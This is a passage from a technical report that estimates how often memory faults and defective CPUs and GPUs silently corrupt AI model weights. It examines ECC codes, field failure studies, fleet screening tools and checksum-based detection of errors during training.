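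Server memory commonly applies the same idea to 64 data bits with 8 check bits. Seven check bits define groups, and the eighth covers the whole 72-bit word. The seven groups can come out odd or even in 128 combinations. When the whole word is odd, 72 of those combinations point to a position in the word. The other 56 match no position, so the decoder reports an uncorrectable error. Three flips in random positions therefore have about a 72 in 128 (56%) chance of causing a false repair. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a new memory code, quotes about 55% from earlier research. With four flips the whole word is even, and in about 1 case in 128 every group is even too, so the decoder accepts the word as error-free.

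### Chipkill, on-die correction and scrubbing

A DDR4 server module typically spreads each 72-bit word over 18 chips, with four bits from each. If one chip fails, it can corrupt four bits in every word, which is more than SECDED can repair. Chipkill codes can rebuild a failed chip's data because they treat all the bits from one chip as a single symbol and repair the whole symbol, however many of its bits are wrong. They are usually based on Reed–Solomon codes, which need two check symbols for every wrong symbol they can repair. In AMD's version, as Kim and colleagues describe it, two successive 4-bit transfers from a chip make one 8-bit symbol, and two redundant chips hold the check symbols needed to rebuild the data from any one chip.

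Each DDR5 chip corrects errors internally, or on-die, using 8 check bits for every 128 data bits, which is enough to repair one wrong bit but not to recognize two. The toy code would have the same weakness without position 8. In the table's second row, its decoder would then add groups 1 and 4, flip position 5, and turn two wrong bits into three.

Those three wrong bits then reach the server's own SECDED decoder. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that on-die correction turns about 45% of two-bit errors into three-bit errors, and that SECDED falsely repairs about 55% of those. So about a quarter of two-bit errors would become silent, although SECDED alone would have detected all of them. DDR5's designers addressed this with a rule called bounded fault, which Criss, Bains and colleagues (2020) describe. The on-die code must keep any false repair inside the small region, typically 16 bits,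 where the original errors were. A chipkill code can then still treat the damage as one bad symbol.

On-die correction also hides information needed to estimate the mutation rate. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) reports that manufacturers treat both the codes and the error rates those codes mask as proprietary, because on-die correction lets them sell chips with marginal cells.

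Scrubbing regularly reads all of memory and repairs errors that have built up. Without it, a flipped bit in a word that no program reads could remain until a second bit in the same word flipped. On the Cielo supercomputer, a full pass took 24 hours.

### Protection in current AI accelerators

According to NVIDIA's documentation, its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs correct single-bit errors and have several ways of dealing with errors they can't correct. Row remapping replaces a bad row of memory cells with a spare one. Dynamic page offlining stops programs from using a bad stretch of memory until the GPU restarts. Error containment ends only the programs that were using the bad data, whereas on the earlier Volta GPUs an uncorrectable error affected every program running at the time.

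The A100's main memory, caches and registers all have SECDED. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) puts the space for check bits in current GPU memories at 2 bytes per 32-byte block, half the proportion in a DDR4 server module. GPUs can't readily use chipkill, because each block is stored entirely on one memory chip. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues, 2021), a study from NVIDIA, calls full-device correction "expensive and impractical" for GPUs.

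From its third generation, HBM partly makes up for this with stronger on-die correction than DDR5 has, repairing clusters of up to 16 wrong bits. According to Kim and colleagues, each 32-byte block in HBM4 has 4 bytes of on-die check bits, 2 bytes for the processor's code and 1 byte to protect the data in transit. The on-die code doesn't follow the bounded-fault rule, so a false repair can spread errors beyond what the processor's code can handle.

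### The chance of two independent flips in one word

It is easy to calculate how often SECDED would fail if every flip were independent. Let λ be the flip rate of a single bit (a different quantity from the λ in the formula for U) and T the time between scrubs. The chance that a given bit flips between two scrubs is λT, and the chance that a given pair of bits both flip is (λT)². A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs, so

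chance of two flips in one word between scrubs ≈ 2,556 × (λT)².

For λ, take the highest figure in Sridharan and colleagues' comparison of single-bit transient faults on Hopper and Cielo. One vendor's chips on Cielo had 31.85 FIT each, and a chip held about 1.07 billion bits. That gives

λ = 31.85 / (1,000,000,000 × 1,070,000,000) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour.

If T is 24 hours, the chance that one word gets two flips is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁷ a day. A trillion 8-bit weights fill 125 billion words, so the chance that this happens in any of those words is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ a day. The expected wait is about 17 trillion years.

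The formula squares λ, so it also squares any mistake in λ. Using the upper end of Google's count of logged errors, 70,000 per billion hours per megabit, would make λ about 2.4 million times too high and give an expected double flip every three years.

The scrub interval matters much less. If the scrubber ran only once a year, the wait would still be 46 billion years. A lasting fault makes more difference, because the code can correct only one bad bit per word. If one of the data pins on a chip breaks, every word stored across that group of chips has one bad bit. On Cielo such a group held 268 million words. A flip in any other bit of those words would be uncorrectable, and the expected wait for one is about 200 years at the same λ, however often the scrubber runs, because scrubbing can't repair a pin.

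### Faults that change several bits

Uncorrectable errors are far more common than once in 17 trillion years, because the bits in a word often go wrong together. Memory cells share circuits, and when a shared circuit fails, all of its cells can fail. Kim and colleagues give the example of the subwordline driver, which switches on a short stretch of a row. In DDR5, a defective driver can corrupt up to 16 bits in a single access. In HBM3, according to Ko and colleagues, it can corrupt 32, twice what the on-die code can repair.

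Logs from the Perlmutter supercomputer are also evidence that bit errors are not independent. About 4.5% of its GPUs had single-bit errors. If double-bit errors had occurred in GPUs at random, one or two of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors should also have had single-bit errors. Zhu and colleagues found that 29 did, in most cases on the same day as the double-bit errors.

Beigi and colleagues used DDR4 field data from server memory to calculate how many of the observed faults would cause uncorrectable errors under different codes. With SECDED, the rate was 17.16 FIT per chip for one vendor and 22.94 for the other, about 24% of all faults in both cases. Codes that rely on bounded faults would reduce this to about 5 FIT. Under chipkill, the rate was zero because the calculation considered only faults in one chip at a time, all of which chipkill is designed to correct. Real machines also have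 faults that affect several chips. Sridharan and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which chipkill had 42 times fewer uncorrected errors than SECDED.

By this count SECDED repairs about 76% of faults. Counting log entries gives much higher figures. A study of the Blue Waters supercomputer reported that chipkill had corrected 99.997% of all logged errors. Sridharan and colleagues repeated the calculation for their own machines and got 99.991% for Hopper and 99.806% for Cielo. Yet Cielo, whose code could correct a failed chip, had a third of the uncorrected error rate of Hopper, whose code could only detect one. The percentages mostly reflect how many successful repairs a few broken cells added to the log. Using 0.99997 as c in the formula, with an r that counts faults, therefore gives a mutation rate that is far too low.

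Maintenance also changes the rate. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that uncorrectable memory errors affected 0.03% of Facebook's servers a month. These errors were 69 times rarer than correctable ones at Facebook, but only 25 times rarer in Google's older data. Facebook's software flagged a server for repair once it had more than 100 correctable errors in a week, and the study suggests this may have removed failing memory before it got worse.

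Ko and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, uncorrectable errors in the GPUs' HBM3 memory interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours. For one GPU, that is an error every 295,000 hours. The H100s on Delta had such errors about three times as often.

The table converts these rates to the memory that a trillion 8-bit weights would fill.

| Memory | Measured rate of uncorrectable errors | Expected wait for a trillion weights |
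|---|---|---|
| DDR4 with SECDED (Beigi and colleagues) | 17 to 23 FIT per chip | 5 to 7 years |
| A100, Perlmutter (Zhu and colleagues) | 77 events in 45.79 million GPU-hours | 3 years |
| A100, Polaris (Zhu and colleagues) | 44 events in 14.66 million GPU-hours | 1.5 years |
| A100, Delta (Cui and colleagues) | One in 283,271 GPU-hours | 1.3 years |
| H100, Delta (Cui and colleagues) | One in 88,768 GPU-hours | 1 year |
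| H100, Llama 3 training (Ko and colleagues) | One in 295,000 GPU-hours | 2.7 years |

The Perlmutter and Polaris figures cover only double-bit errors, while Delta's include repeated single-bit errors at one address. Despite this difference, the figures agree to within a factor of seven, and all are trillions of times higher than the estimate that assumes bits flip independently.

### Errors that stop the job and errors that pass silently

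The hardware detected nearly all the errors in that table, and a detected error seldom causes a mutation. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of the Summit supercomputer, found that double-bit errors always ended the job. In one case on Delta, an H100 had a double-bit error, the user's job failed, and the machine was out of service for 19 hours. The damaged copy is then gone and the operator starts a new one from a checkpoint, so such an error counts as caught when estimating mutations.

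Cui and colleagues found that containment failed for about 8% of the uncorrectable errors on Delta's H100s. In those cases, bad data may have reached other programs before anyone reset the GPU. If one of those programs was saving weights or notes at the time, it could have saved a wrong value.

Silent errors matter most for U, but logs don't record them. Sridharan and colleagues found an upper limit on their rate in server memory. Cielo's chipkill code recorded which bits were wrong in each error it corrected, so the researchers could identify faults that had put more than two wrong bits in a word, which SECDED might have missed. The rates were 21.7, 1.8 and 0.2 FIT per chip for the three vendors. For a trillion weights stored in that memory, these rates amount to one such fault every 8 months, 8.5 years or 77 years.

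The true silent rate would be lower, because SECDED detects many of these larger errors. The eight check bits have 256 possible combinations. One indicates no error, and 72 each identify a single bit to correct. If the wrong bits form a random pattern, SECDED lets through about 73 in 256 of these errors, or 29%. That lengthens the waits to about 2.5, 30 and 270 years. Also, 30% of the faults produced a two-bit error before a larger one, and SECDED would have detected it and stopped the job.

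GPU memory does better on this measure because its code has 16 check bits for each 32-byte block. That makes 65,536 combinations, of which SECDED would accept 273, or 0.4%. If the processor uses the 16 bits only to detect errors, it accepts a single combination, and the share that gets through falls to about 0.002%. Kim and colleagues report that, for this reason, most systems with HBM4 only detect errors at the processor and leave repairs to the on-die code. But H100s correct single-bit errors at the processor, according to Ko and colleagues.

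These shares give a rough estimate of the rate of silent errors in GPU memory. Delta's H100s had 17 double-bit errors in 2.1 million GPU-hours, which is one every 1.4 years in the memory needed to hold a trillion weights. If 0.4% of multi-bit errors go undetected, there should be one silent error for about every 240 detected ones, or one every 330 years or so. Dividing that rate by the upper raw rate of 0.0002 faults an hour gives a 1 − c of about 0.002.

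This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because the errors are not random patterns. Many involve exactly two bits, which SECDED always detects. Others are clusters, which a particular code may handle better or worse than average, so the result depends heavily on the exact code. Sullivan and colleagues measured the clusters in an HBM2 GPU under a neutron beam and designed codes to match. These codes used no more check bits than SECDED and reduced the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude.

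The effect of a silent error in the weights depends on which bit flips. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, where a flip in the lowest bit changes a weight by less than 1%, while a flip in the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and intermediate results of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model's score on a multiple-choice test dropped noticeably at one flip per 10 billion bits, or about 13 flips among all its weights. At ten times that rate, it did no better than guessing.

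### What memory codes cannot cover

An error-correcting code detects only changes made after the processor encodes a word, so a weight that was already wrong will pass every later read and scrub.

The code may also miss a correct word in the wrong place. If an error on the address wires sends a write to the wrong row, the intended row keeps its old contents and another row loses its data, but both hold valid words. DDR3 and DDR4 modules can guard against this with a parity bit for commands and addresses, blocking the write when the parity doesn't match. Sridharan and colleagues found that on Cielo this check caught errors at 72% of the rate of uncorrected data errors, so a machine without it could suffer a good deal of corruption that no data code can detect.

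Data can also be corrupted on the way to memory. The processor's error-correcting code checks words only when they are read, so an error from a bad transfer may go undetected for a long time. By then the processor may no longer have the original to resend. Newer memories therefore check data on arrival, but HBM uses only one parity bit for every 32 data pins, which misses any even number of wrong bits.

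Inside the processor, the large caches generally have ECC, but some smaller structures have only parity, which can detect a single wrong bit but not repair it. On Cielo, those smaller structures produced five times as many uncorrected errors as all the ECC-protected memory on the processors. Cui and colleagues note that little information is available on how GPU hardware other than caches and memory recovers from errors.

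Error-correcting codes (ECC) for memory do not cover the circuits that multiply and add, because each circuit's output is a new number with no stored check bits to compare it with. ByteDance found that counts of ECC errors do not track silent data corruption, so a machine that logs no ECC errors may still be computing wrong results.

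## Estimating errors from defective processors

Error-correcting codes in memory do not catch processors' arithmetic errors, so an estimate of how often these errors occur has to start with the processors. GPU defects matter mainly during training, but CPU defects can also corrupt weights and saved state, because CPUs read checkpoints, often convert the weights to another format, and write the notes that agents keep. Most published measurements are of CPUs.

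### How operators found CPUs that compute wrongly

A modern CPU contains many cores, each of which can run a program on its own. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta in 2021 traced rows missing from a data-processing program's output to a single core. The program used a power function to calculate each file's size. For 1.1 to the 53rd power, that core returned 0 instead of 156.24, so the program treated the file as empty and left out its rows. Nothing crashed, and the hardware logged no error. Engineers can take months to trace such a case back to a chip.

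In the same year, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* that Google was finding "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", meaning cores whose errors come and go. This figure counts cores per machine, and a machine may hold more than one CPU. If there were three bad cores in 3,000 machines, each with two 50-core CPUs, the rate would be one bad core per 1,000 machines, per 2,000 CPUs or per 100,000 cores. Meta's first figure, hundreds of CPUs in hundreds of thousands of machines, also mixes units.

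### The share of CPUs with a defect

Alibaba's cloud division published a more exact count in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023): 3.61 of every 10,000 CPUs computed wrongly without reporting an error. The study tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centers over 32 months. The chips' manufacturer supplied the 633 test programs, which imitate cloud work such as matrix calculation and check the results, and confirmed every faulty processor.

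| When Alibaba ran the tests | Defective CPUs found per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data center | 0.18 |
| After reinstalling a machine's system software | 2.306 |
| Regular tests during service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

The first three stages add up to 3.262, or 90% of the total, and Wang and colleagues class them all as tests before production. Even so, more than one in ten of the defective CPUs may have done real work. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, a longer version of the study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the tests after reinstallation are run on processors that have already been deployed, so they also catch defects that develop with use. Only the first two stages, with about a quarter of the total, clearly came before any service.

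The share of defective CPUs also varied between designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs were no better than older ones. The lowest figure is based on very few defective CPUs. Alibaba tested hundreds of thousands of CPUs of each design, and at 0.082 per 10,000, only two or three in 300,000 would be defective.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centers cause silent errors, nearly three times Alibaba's 361. Across 11 hardware platforms, the share ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. The platforms have been in service for different lengths of time, and Google's tests have improved, so a difference between two platforms may come from the testing rather than the chips. Google replaces about 5,000 chips per million for manufacturing defects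 of all kinds, including those that only cause crashes, compared with the 100 to 500 that the industry expects.

Google found most of its defective machines after deploying them. On one widely used platform, a few days of testing before deployment found 12% of them. Tests during service found another 29%, crash records and similar signs found 49%, and checks built into important software found the remaining 10%. These percentages cover all defective machines, including ones that may never have produced a silent error.

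Some defects are present from the start, and others develop as transistors weaken. Of the Alibaba CPUs that went bad in service, about 94% were found within three years. Alibaba gives CPUs less work after the third year and retires them after about five, so this figure doesn't show that older CPUs are safer. Meta ran the same calculation on one device every day for six months before the device first gave a wrong answer.

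### Which results come out wrong

Wang and colleagues closely studied 30 faulty processors found by Alibaba, of which 21 made mistakes in calculation. The other nine had trouble keeping data consistent, so one core could read an outdated version of data that another had just changed. About half of the faulty processors had only one bad core. In the rest, all the cores were bad, though some failed orders of magnitude more often than others on the same test.

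Calculation errors were most common in work with floating-point numbers, the usual format for AI weights. Such a number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its exact value. Most bit flips changed the fraction, so most errors were small. In 64-bit numbers, 97.5% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.01%. In 32-bit numbers, half changed it by less than 2.7%. Errors in 32-bit integers were relatively larger, and more than a third of them exceeded the correct value itself.

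Some of the small errors would disappear when a weight was saved in bfloat16, which keeps only the top 7 of the 23 fraction bits in a 32-bit number. When software rounds to the nearest bfloat16 value, a flip in any of the lowest 15 bits makes no difference, except in the rare case of an exact tie. But neighboring bfloat16 values are less than 0.8% apart, and half of the 32-bit errors were at least 2.7%, so at least half of the 32-bit errors would have changed the stored weight.

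Defects in some kinds of circuit are more likely to cause silent errors than defects in others. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated chips in *Veritas*, a joint project of the University of Athens and Meta. They modeled five CPU designs and gave each simulated chip one logic gate whose output was stuck at 0 or 1. They ran 30 programs to the end and compared the output with that of a healthy chip. The experiment took about 67.5 million runs, equivalent to testing 225,000 faulty chips.

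Faulty integer adders caused the fewest silent errors. Programs use these adders constantly to compute memory addresses and select the next instruction, so a wrong sum tends to cause a crash that someone notices. Vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, caused orders of magnitude more silent errors. Their results are data rather than addresses, and a wrong result usually passes into the output. Multipliers also have about 30 times as many gates as adders, so they are more likely to contain a faulty gate.

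Meta's real machines showed the same pattern. In tests that repeatedly exercised each kind of circuit, vector units produced between 341 and 5,954 times as many silent errors as the least error-prone integer adders. A permanently stuck gate is more severe than many real defects, so Chatzopoulos and colleagues treat their simulated rates as upper limits. Chip design mattered much less than the kind of circuit. When the researchers assumed the same share of defective chips for each of the five designs, the total error rates differed by a factor of about 1.5.

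Two studies from 2026 disagree about how far one can trace such errors to a particular circuit. SEVI, a study of vector instructions by researchers including engineers at Meta, started with more than 2,500 suspect machines and analyzed 18 that made errors. It identified the vector multiplier as the vulnerable part. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) object in *ITHICA* that SEVI tested only vector instructions. In their own study at Google, vector instructions gave wrong results on 46 servers, but other instructions also did so on 31 of those servers, which suggests that the defect is often in a part of the processor that the instructions share. The objection seems right, but it matters little for estimating the mutation rate. That requires knowing which operations give wrong results, and the studies agree on this. Floating-point and vector instructions accounted for 92.9% of the errors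 that Vavelidou and colleagues recorded, and programs that convert weights between formats use both heavily.

### How often a defective CPU makes an error

When a CPU failed a test, Alibaba's engineers ran that test repeatedly and counted the errors. The frequency ranged from one error in 100 minutes to hundreds a minute, and it was higher than one a minute in just over half of the combinations of CPU and test. One faulty processor in ordinary service caused 26 reports of invalid data in about 4.5 hours.

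Heat accounts for some of this range. On six of 27 processors, the error frequency grew exponentially with temperature. One CPU failed a test only above 59°C, well within its normal operating range, and produced no errors in days of testing below that temperature. Another had a defective core that failed only when neighboring cores were busy. Those cores shared no faulty part with it, but they shared a cooling system, so their work warmed it.

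Whether a defective processor makes an error also depends on the data. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a chip that could compute 3 × 5 correctly every time but return 10 for 3 × 4. Errors also depend on how intensively a program uses the faulty instruction. In Wang and colleagues' study, the tests that failed used it orders of magnitude more often than the tests that passed.

Vavelidou and colleagues doubt that this explains much. They looked at 22 servers on which only one test program had detected an error, although other programs used the same instruction. On 13 of them, the program that detected the error was not the one that used the instruction most. They argue that the sequence of instructions just before the failing one mattered more. Most of the failing instructions gave correct results in more than 99% of the places where a program used them. When the researchers ran each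 failing instruction by itself for 100 hours, only one of 14 servers made the error again.

Google measured a much lower frequency than Alibaba. In many tests of CPUs already known to cause silent errors, Mitra and colleagues found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking. That is 0.00082 an hour, or about one every 51 days. Alibaba's lowest frequency, 0.01 a minute or 0.6 an hour, is more than 700 times Google's median.

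Most of this gap probably comes from the companies' different denominators. Alibaba counted only time spent on a test that the CPU was known to fail, so it measured how often a defect causes errors while a program runs operations that trigger it. Google divided by all of its checking time, most of which presumably went to tests that the chip passed. To estimate errors in ordinary work, Alibaba's frequencies have to be multiplied by the share of that work that resembles the failing test. Google's median already includes something like that share, so multiplying by it again would make the result far too low.

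A median also doesn't show how bad the worst chips are. On one of the servers that Vavelidou and colleagues tested, a single type of vector multiplication gave wrong results for about 20 billion inputs. Another server made only about 20 errors of any kind in the same set of tests. If a few CPUs are that bad, they account for nearly all the wrong results in a data center, and the average frequency is many times the median. The average is the right figure for predicting total errors, while the median better describes a typical defective chip.

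### Screening and the defects it misses

Operators look for defective CPUs in two ways. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade. It runs calculations with known answers, typically for minutes at a time, and moves any machine that fails into a quarantine pool. Meta's Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds on machines that are still serving users. These tests can slow down a machine's other work, so engineers had to adjust Ripple for each type of workload.

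Of the machines that Fleetscanner or Ripple detected with one family of CPU defects, 70% were found by both tools, 23% only by Fleetscanner, and 7% only by Ripple. Ripple found the shared 70% within 15 days, while Fleetscanner needed about six months to cover the whole fleet. Ripple found machines that Fleetscanner missed because some defects appear when a core switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, which doesn't happen during long uninterrupted tests. Meta (2022) therefore recommends using both methods. By 2025, according to Chatzopoulos and colleagues, Fleetscanner covered the fleet in about 60 days and Ripple in about seven.

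The percentages are shares of the defects that Meta detected, so they don't reflect how many defects both tools missed. The testing time per machine is also short. Fleetscanner ran for about 4 billion seconds in roughly its first three years. Spread over a million machines (Meta has more), that comes to 67 minutes each. A CPU that made errors at Google's median frequency would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of making one in that time. Meta's tests do better than this because its engineers aim them at defects they have seen before, so the tests can easily miss unfamiliar ones.

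Google gets much of its information about defective cores from crashes. Its software flags a core if, within 30 days, a machine's operating system crashes at least five times, in at least three different places in the code, and at least 80% of the crashes happen on that core. A software bug would tend to cause crashes in the same place in the code on any core. In more than 70% of the cases that met this rule, further tests showed that the core caused silent errors. The rule can't find a core that computes wrongly but never causes a crash.

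ITHICA, the tool that Vavelidou and colleagues built at Stanford and Google, finds errors that ordinary tests miss. Many tests check only the final result, for example by encrypting a text, decrypting it and comparing it with the original, so they can miss an error that cancels out along the way. ITHICA rewrites a program so that it performs individual instructions twice and compares the answers. This works only if a defective chip doesn't make the same mistake both times, which was the case on nearly all the servers where the researchers found errors. In 24% of the mismatches, both answers were wrong but different.

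The researchers tried ITHICA on more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective. The checks written by the tests' own programmers found 64 bad servers, while ITHICA's checks within the same programs found 89, or 39% more. ITHICA works without a known final answer, so it can also turn ordinary software into a test. When the researchers applied it to programs that imitate Google's everyday work, they found 11 bad servers that every other test had missed.

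These numbers also show why it is hard to estimate how many defects remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times. The native checks found 58 of ITHICA's 89 servers, or 65%. If they had also found 65% of all the bad servers, there would be about 98 in total, only about three more than the 95 that the two kinds of check had found together. The everyday programs then turned up 11 more. The method assumes that the two searches miss defects independently, but two kinds of check inside the same test programs tend to miss the same ones.

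Testing can miss even a known defect. Vavelidou and colleagues spent more than 2,000 hours testing each of 20 servers that had failed at least one earlier test, and six of them produced no errors. At Alibaba, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a defect in one group of tens of thousands of CPUs, so most of the testing time detected nothing. *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's machines, argues for testing continuously with many kinds of complex programs.

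Missed defects make the published share of defective chips too low. They also make the published error frequencies too high for a typical defective chip, because the chips that rarely make errors are the hardest to catch. The total number of errors is still too low, because it leaves out the errors made by the missed chips.

### From a share of chips to errors per hour

"One in a thousand" is a share of chips, but writers often treat it as a rate. A post on Computer Architecture Today refers to "error occurrence rates" on the order of one fault in a thousand devices. Dixit and colleagues also call this figure an occurrence rate.

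Turning the share into a rate takes three more quantities:

errors per CPU-hour = d × (T / L) × w × e.

Here d is the share of CPUs that do some work while defective. T is the average time such a CPU works before screening removes it, and L is the normal service life, so T / L is the fraction of that life during which it can cause errors. A share w of its work triggers the defect, and e is the number of errors per hour during that work. The result is an average over all CPUs, including healthy ones.

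No operator has published this number for its fleet, partly because of secrecy. Chatzopoulos and colleagues write that six years of monitoring have let Meta derive fleet-wide rates of silent errors, but their paper gives only ratios, such as one circuit's rate relative to another's. They explain that Meta keeps its true share of defective chips confidential and that they do not know how likely each circuit is to be the faulty one. Wang and colleagues suspect that Google and Meta kept their early figures vague for business reasons.

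The rate is also hard to measure. An operator can count only the silent errors that a test or a program's own checks catch. To estimate the rest, it would have to repeat a sample of ordinary work on processors it trusted. Operators also take a chip out of service as soon as they identify it as defective, so they can no longer observe how often it makes errors in real use.

Published figures allow a low and a high estimate. The low estimate uses the rate of defective CPUs that Alibaba found in regular tests, 0.348 per 10,000, and assumes that screening removes each one after 15 days, the time Ripple needs to find most of the defects it can detect. The high estimate uses the rate for Google's worst platform, 1,857 per million, and assumes that removal takes six months, as it could under Fleetscanner alone in its early years. Both estimates assume a service life of five years.

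That leaves e and w. The low estimate uses Google's median of 0.00082 wrong outputs an hour, which already includes w because it covers a broad mix of tests. The high estimate uses the rate from Alibaba's faulty processor, which made 26 errors in 4.5 hours, or 5.8 an hour. This rate also includes w because the processor was doing its normal work. A CPU that made 100 errors a minute in the laboratory would have about the same rate if it spent 0.1% of its time on the work that triggers the defect.

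| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of CPUs that work while defective, d | 0.0000348 | 0.001857 |
| Fraction of service life before removal, T / L | 0.0082 | 0.1 |
| Errors per hour in normal use, w × e | 0.00082 | 5.8 |
| Errors per CPU-hour, averaged over all CPUs | 0.00000000023 | 0.0011 |
| Errors in a data center with 100,000 CPUs | One in 4.9 years | 107 an hour |

A direct count gives the same answers. In the low case, three or four of 100,000 CPUs become defective during their five years. Each runs for 360 hours and is expected to make 0.3 errors, so together they produce about one error. In the high case, 186 become defective, and each makes about 25,000 errors before screening removes it.

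The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 5 million. The share of defective chips, the figure usually quoted, accounts for a factor of only 53, and the time before removal for a factor of 12. The remaining factor of 7,000 comes from the frequency of errors in normal use. A good measurement of how often defective chips make errors in normal use would therefore narrow the range far more than a more exact count of those chips.

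The true rate could fall outside this range. The low estimate uses a median, although the average is probably much higher, and it leaves out every CPU that screening missed. A missed CPU may stay in service for its whole life, which would make T / L equal to 1 and raise the high estimate tenfold for such chips. But Alibaba's engineers noticed the processor with 26 errors because it made so many, and a typical defective processor may make far fewer. Combining Google's overall share of one in a thousand with its median frequency and six months before removal gives about 0.00000008 errors per CPU-hour, or one error every five days in the same data center. This is a better single guess than either end of the range, but it is probably too low, for the same reasons as the low estimate.

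The earlier estimate for memory was one silent error in about 330 years for a trillion weights on H100 GPUs, or roughly 0.00000035 an hour. The low CPU estimate is about 1,500 times smaller and the high one about 3,000 times larger, so it is unclear from published data whether memory or a CPU is more likely to corrupt a copy in an hour of exposure. The hours of exposure also differ, because weights sit in memory for as long as a copy runs, while a CPU's hours count toward the mutation rate only when it is writing weights or saved state. The CPU estimates are also averages of a very uneven risk, since nearly all copies pass through healthy CPUs and the few that pass through a defective one may pick up many errors at once. A wrong result from a CPU normally goes uncorrected, and a checksum computed afterward will match it, so c for this path is close to zero unless someone repeats the calculation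 on another chip.

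## Estimating how often training writes errors into the weights

Training rewrites every weight many thousands of times, whereas a serving copy only reads them. GPUs do most of this work, and some have the same kind of defect that Google, Meta and Alibaba found in CPUs. A wrong result from one of these GPUs can end up in the checkpoint that developers later load into every copy. The published counts of silent corruption in training are easier to turn into a rate than those for CPUs, because two of them include the number of GPU-hours.

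### How one wrong gradient reaches every copy

Training repeats one cycle, called a step. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software computes the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicted the text. The software then works backward through the model to compute each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps for its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

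Large runs divide each batch among many replicas, which are groups of GPUs that each hold the same weights. The software averages the gradients from all the replicas, so every replica makes the same update. Suppose a run has 1,000 replicas and the correct gradient for one weight is 0.02 on all of them, but a defective GPU in one replica returns 5. The average is then

(999 × 0.02 + 5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.025,

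and in the simplest training method all 1,000 replicas move that weight 25% too far. Comparing the replicas afterward reveals nothing, because they agree. The software then saves the wrong weight in the next checkpoint as if it were correct. Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, so the wrong value continues to affect later updates.

An error that produces NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined value) is easy to notice because everything computed from it is also NaN, and the run soon stops. Errors that produce ordinary-looking numbers are harder to notice. Meta warns that training can then seem to progress without improving the model, and that the effects may take weeks or months to show.

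If an error enters the weights before developers copy the model, every copy inherits it. The error makes the copies differ from the model that healthy hardware would have produced, but not from one another. Training adds differences between copies only when developers train some of them further, for example by fine-tuning each one for a different customer.

### Checking a matrix product with sums

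Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it that dates from 1984. Let C be the product of matrices A and B, and let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Since C = AB, two routes must give the same row sums:

C·**1** = A·(B·**1**).

If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. These sums can also be computed without C. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a defective chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of C would add up to 42, and the mismatch would reveal an error in that row. Two errors that cancel out within a row would go undetected.

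Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the result takes only about 17 million, plus some additions.

Rounding makes the check less reliable. Training software usually stores matrices in bfloat16, which has so few digits that it can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512. Suppose the first row of A is (25, 30). The exact first row of C is then (335, 390), but bfloat16 can't represent 335, so a healthy chip stores 336. The stored row adds up to 726, while the other route gives 25 × 11 + 30 × 15 = 725, so the sums differ even though the chip worked correctly. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, rounding alone would typically shift the sum by about 37. An engineer who ignores differences of that size can miss real errors, and one who doesn't will get constant false alarms. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried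 checks like this on faulty machines and could not detect the errors reliably.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a detection system they built at ByteDance that checks for errors before the final rounding. GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in a 32-bit format, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS takes its row sums from the 32-bit results. In tests with deliberate errors, these sums detected nearly all errors of a size that sums of rounded values almost never caught. Sums of rounded values did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

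When two sums differ by more than a threshold, AEGIS saves the suspicious row and repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. It reports an error only if the repeated result differs from the first. AEGIS separately checks calculations that the training software already does twice. To save memory, this software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when it works backward through the model. On a healthy GPU the two results should be identical in every bit, so AEGIS compares short fingerprints of them.

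### What ByteDance found in 35 million GPU-hours

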